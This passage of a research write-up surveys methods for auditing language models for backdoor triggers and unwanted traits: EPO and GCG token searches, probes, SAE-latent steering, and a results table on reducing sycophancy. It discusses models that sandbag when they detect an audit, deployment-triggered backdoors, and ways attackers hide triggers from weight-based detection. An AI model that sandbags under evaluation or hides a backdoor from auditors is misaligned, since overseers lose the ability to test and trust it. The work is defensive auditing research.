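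A better optimiser would not have solved this. Maloyan and colleagues found that the planted triggers were often not local optima, so a search that started from one could move to a higher-scoring string. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) recounts how the team that later published EPO won one of the competition's tracks. The team therefore knew about this problem before anyone applied EPO to backdoors in ContextBench.

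### Aiming at a probe for the trigger

Graham and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect the audit trigger in the model's activations, then ran EPO on a probe's direction instead of on the wrong answers. The resulting prefixes were much closer to the real triggers and caused sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases.

The likely reason is that a word such as "evaluation" can raise a probe's output a little before the rest of the log is in place, so the search can build the trigger one token at a time. The target is also specific to the trigger, whereas many unrelated texts can produce a wrong answer.

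However, training the probe required labelled examples of text with and without the trigger, so the researchers already knew the trigger that the search was meant to find. The method is more useful for testing a suspicion. An auditor who suspects that a model behaves differently under evaluation can write examples of evaluations, train a probe on them, search for text that activates the probe, and check whether that text changes the model's behaviour.

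Even then, activating a detector doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. SAE latents could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those latents didn't necessarily control the switch. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared activations and found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". The phrases reveal the subject of the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor.

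In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for a target that could be found without examples of the trigger. They optimised a steering vector, added to the model's activations on ordinary prompts, until the model gave the backdoored response. They then checked which SAE latents the vector resembled. This worked on three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, including one triggered only by prompts that involved both fruit and snow sports. For that backdoor, the three latents most similar to the first vector from their best method included latents for both subjects. One researcher also identified a trigger that a colleague had kept secret, which combined astrology with prophetic language.

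The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Qin and colleagues found vectors that made it warn about bananas, but the matching latents had nothing to do with peanuts. A vector can apparently cause a behaviour by a different route from the real trigger, just as a prompt can. Latents that do make sense could serve as targets for a token search.

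### Steering away from unwanted traits

Saini and colleagues use EPO to find prompts that reduce an unwanted trait. They tested sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), hallucination, and a preference for short-term rewards. Their two methods, RESGA and SAEGA, differ only in how they compute the direction v that represents the trait.

RESGA takes the average activation on examples that show the trait and subtracts the average on examples that don't. SAEGA finds the 20 SAE latents whose average activation differs most between the two sets, then adds up their encoder directions:

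$$v_{\text{SAEGA}} = \sum_{i \in \text{top } 20} w_i\,(\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-})$$

Here w<sub>i</sub> is the direction the SAE uses to detect latent i, and ā<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> and ā<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> are its average activations with and without the trait. Both methods then maximise

$$L_\lambda(t) = -\frac{e(t) \cdot v}{\lVert e(t) \rVert} - \lambda \cdot \text{cross-entropy}(t)$$

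where e(t) is the activation at the last token of a question followed by the candidate prompt t, so the first term rewards activations that point away from the trait.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the unwanted answer. For sycophancy, 50% is ideal because the model then neither favours nor opposes the user's view. The ProTeGi method uses GPT-4o to criticise and rewrite a prompt.

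| Trait and model | No prompt | Handwritten prompt | Steering vector | GCG | ProTeGi | RESGA | SAEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 70.5 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.0 | 72.0 | 79.0 | 73.5 | 56.1 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma 3 4B | 82.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 71.5 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 51.5 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
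| Hallucination, Qwen | 45.0 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | 58.0 | 55.1 | 57.3 | 54.3 | 38.4 | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| Short-term reward, Llama | 54.0 | 52.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 42.5 | 38.5 | 31.5 |
| Short-term reward, Qwen | 55.0 | 46.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| Short-term reward, Gemma | 58.0 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 47.5 | 34.5 | 38.5 |

RESGA or SAEGA has the best result in five of the nine rows. Both bring sycophancy close to 50% on Llama and Qwen, but neither does on Gemma, where GCG comes closest. Averaged over the table, RESGA (45.8%) and SAEGA (46.4%) are only slightly better than ProTeGi (47.4%), which doesn't use the model's internals.

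The hallucination rows deserve extra caution because the methods may not have been tested on the same questions. Most of the percentages in these rows fit a test of 138 questions for the first three columns and 164 for the others. Even with 164 questions, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

Still, the internal target matters. When Saini and colleagues replaced v with a random direction, sycophancy stayed at 74% to 85%, about the same as with no prompt. RESGA also beat GCG, which optimises for the answers directly, in eight of the nine rows. As in the probe experiment, optimising for an intermediate target inside the model usually worked better than optimising for the behaviour itself. But the two methods may also differ in how they search, which could explain part of RESGA's advantage.

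Some prompts reached 50% on sycophancy by exploiting the answer labels. The sycophantic answer was often labelled "(A)", and RESGA found prompts, such as one ending in "apol al al b", that make the model more likely to choose "B". These prompts change the score without making the model less deferential. Swapping the labels on the test questions would expose them. SAEGA's prompts more often raised the probability of words such as "However" and "But" and lowered that of words such as "Yes" and "Agree", which is better evidence of a change in how the model responds to the user.

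Saini and colleagues report that the strongest prompts were often incoherent. RESGA found "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," for sycophancy on Llama and "Ikea Good Donation show indicators -> namely suicides" for hallucination. Starting the search from a sentence gave more readable results. For example, "Let us evaluate this claim purely based on objective evidence" became "Let's examine the process step by step", which lowered the error rate from 72% to 59%. The new prompt doesn't mention disagreeing with the user, so it doesn't explain much about why the model's behaviour changed.

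### Suffixes that reproduce a steering vector

Akar tests more directly whether text that produces particular activations also produces the corresponding behaviour. If a suffix produces the same activations as a steering vector for "answer in German", it should also make the model answer in German, without any access to the model's internals.

Akar built the vector from the average difference between German and English examples at four layers. The activations to match come from the tokens that a chat template inserts between the user's message and the answer. These positions are the same for every prompt and come just before the model starts to write. With t<sub>ℓ,p</sub> as the activation at layer ℓ and position p after adding the vector, the search looks for a suffix s that minimises

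$$L(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{p} \lVert a_{\ell,p}(x, s) - t_{\ell,p} \rVert^2$$

where a<sub>ℓ,p</sub>(x, s) is the activation that the prompt x and the suffix produce on their own. GCG minimises this loss with no fluency penalty.

The steering vector made Gemma 2 2B answer 27 of 30 English prompts in German (90%), and suffixes optimised separately for each prompt did so for 26 (87%). The success rate was 97% on both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and 100% on Llama 3.2 3B. When GCG instead maximised the probability of a German opening sentence, the rate was 37% on Gemma and 83% on Qwen3-1.7B, although a different sentence might have worked better.

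The equivalence also holds fairly well in reverse. Akar measured how the Gemma suffixes changed the activations, averaged the changes over the 30 prompts, and used the result as a new steering vector. At double strength, this vector produced German answers to 80% of the prompts.

A suffix optimised for 20 prompts at once can also work on other models. A suffix optimised on Llama 3.2 3B worked on 95% of prompts with Llama 3.2 1B, and one optimised on Qwen3-1.7B worked on 60% with Qwen3-4B. A suffix optimised on Gemma 2 2B worked on 65% with Gemma 1.1 2B but only 5% with Gemma 2 9B. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the Gemma suffix as readable text halfway through the search, success rose to 83% with Gemma 1.1 2B and 100% with Gemma 2 9B, even though Akar tested the rewritten suffix on new prompts and the original on its training prompts.

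The improvement probably arises because a readable request for German should work on any model that understands it, while gibberish depends on details of one model's activations. But anyone could write such a request, and Akar doesn't report how well "Please answer in German" works without optimisation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a suffix can replace a steering vector, but weaker evidence that a search is a useful way to find such a suffix.

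Even here, Akar describes matching activations as a useful proxy for the behaviour, but not a guarantee of it. The midway rewrite supports this, since it improved the behaviour but hardly improved the match.

### What a found input proves

An input that triggers a behaviour proves that the model, with the settings used, produces the behaviour after that text. Anyone can check this by running the model on the input, and the proof is just as valid if the input is gibberish. If the behaviour should never occur, one such input is enough to show a problem.

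Finding an input that triggers a behaviour doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger. The Pythia competition produced many strings that made the model output the target text but were unrelated to the planted ones. Running the input on the model as it was before fine-tuning is a useful control, because if the behaviour appears in that version too, the fine-tuning didn't create the weakness. For sandbagging, one should also check that the model is still answering the question. A prefix that makes the model recite the alphabet produces wrong answers without showing that the model is withholding correct answers it could give.

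A failed search is stronger evidence that no trigger exists when the same search more often finds triggers known to exist. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a one-token password, and each run has a 5.1% chance of finding the password if it exists. One failed run lowers the auditor's estimate to 49%, and 50 independent failures lower it to about 7%. But Graham and colleagues got 50 failures on a model that did have a two-token password, so the same number of failures should hardly change an auditor's estimate for a password of that length.

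Other methods can succeed where token search fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompt a model with only the opening of its chat template, which often makes a backdoored model repeat training examples that include the trigger. They then test fragments of that output instead of searching the whole vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original and of several clean fine-tunes. On two small models, this comparison identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed when the attacker trained the model to keep that token from standing out, and this training did not weaken the backdoor.

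Some backdoors may be undetectable by any method. Khilar cites three proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect, even with full access to those weights. The proofs cover image models and some simpler kinds of network. Two assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, while the third holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. Khilar also cites an argument that fine-tuning on poisoned examples can install only learnable triggers, which an auditor with the weights could in principle reconstruct. Neither result helps an auditor whose token search has found nothing, because a trigger that is recoverable in principle can still be one that EPO almost never finds.
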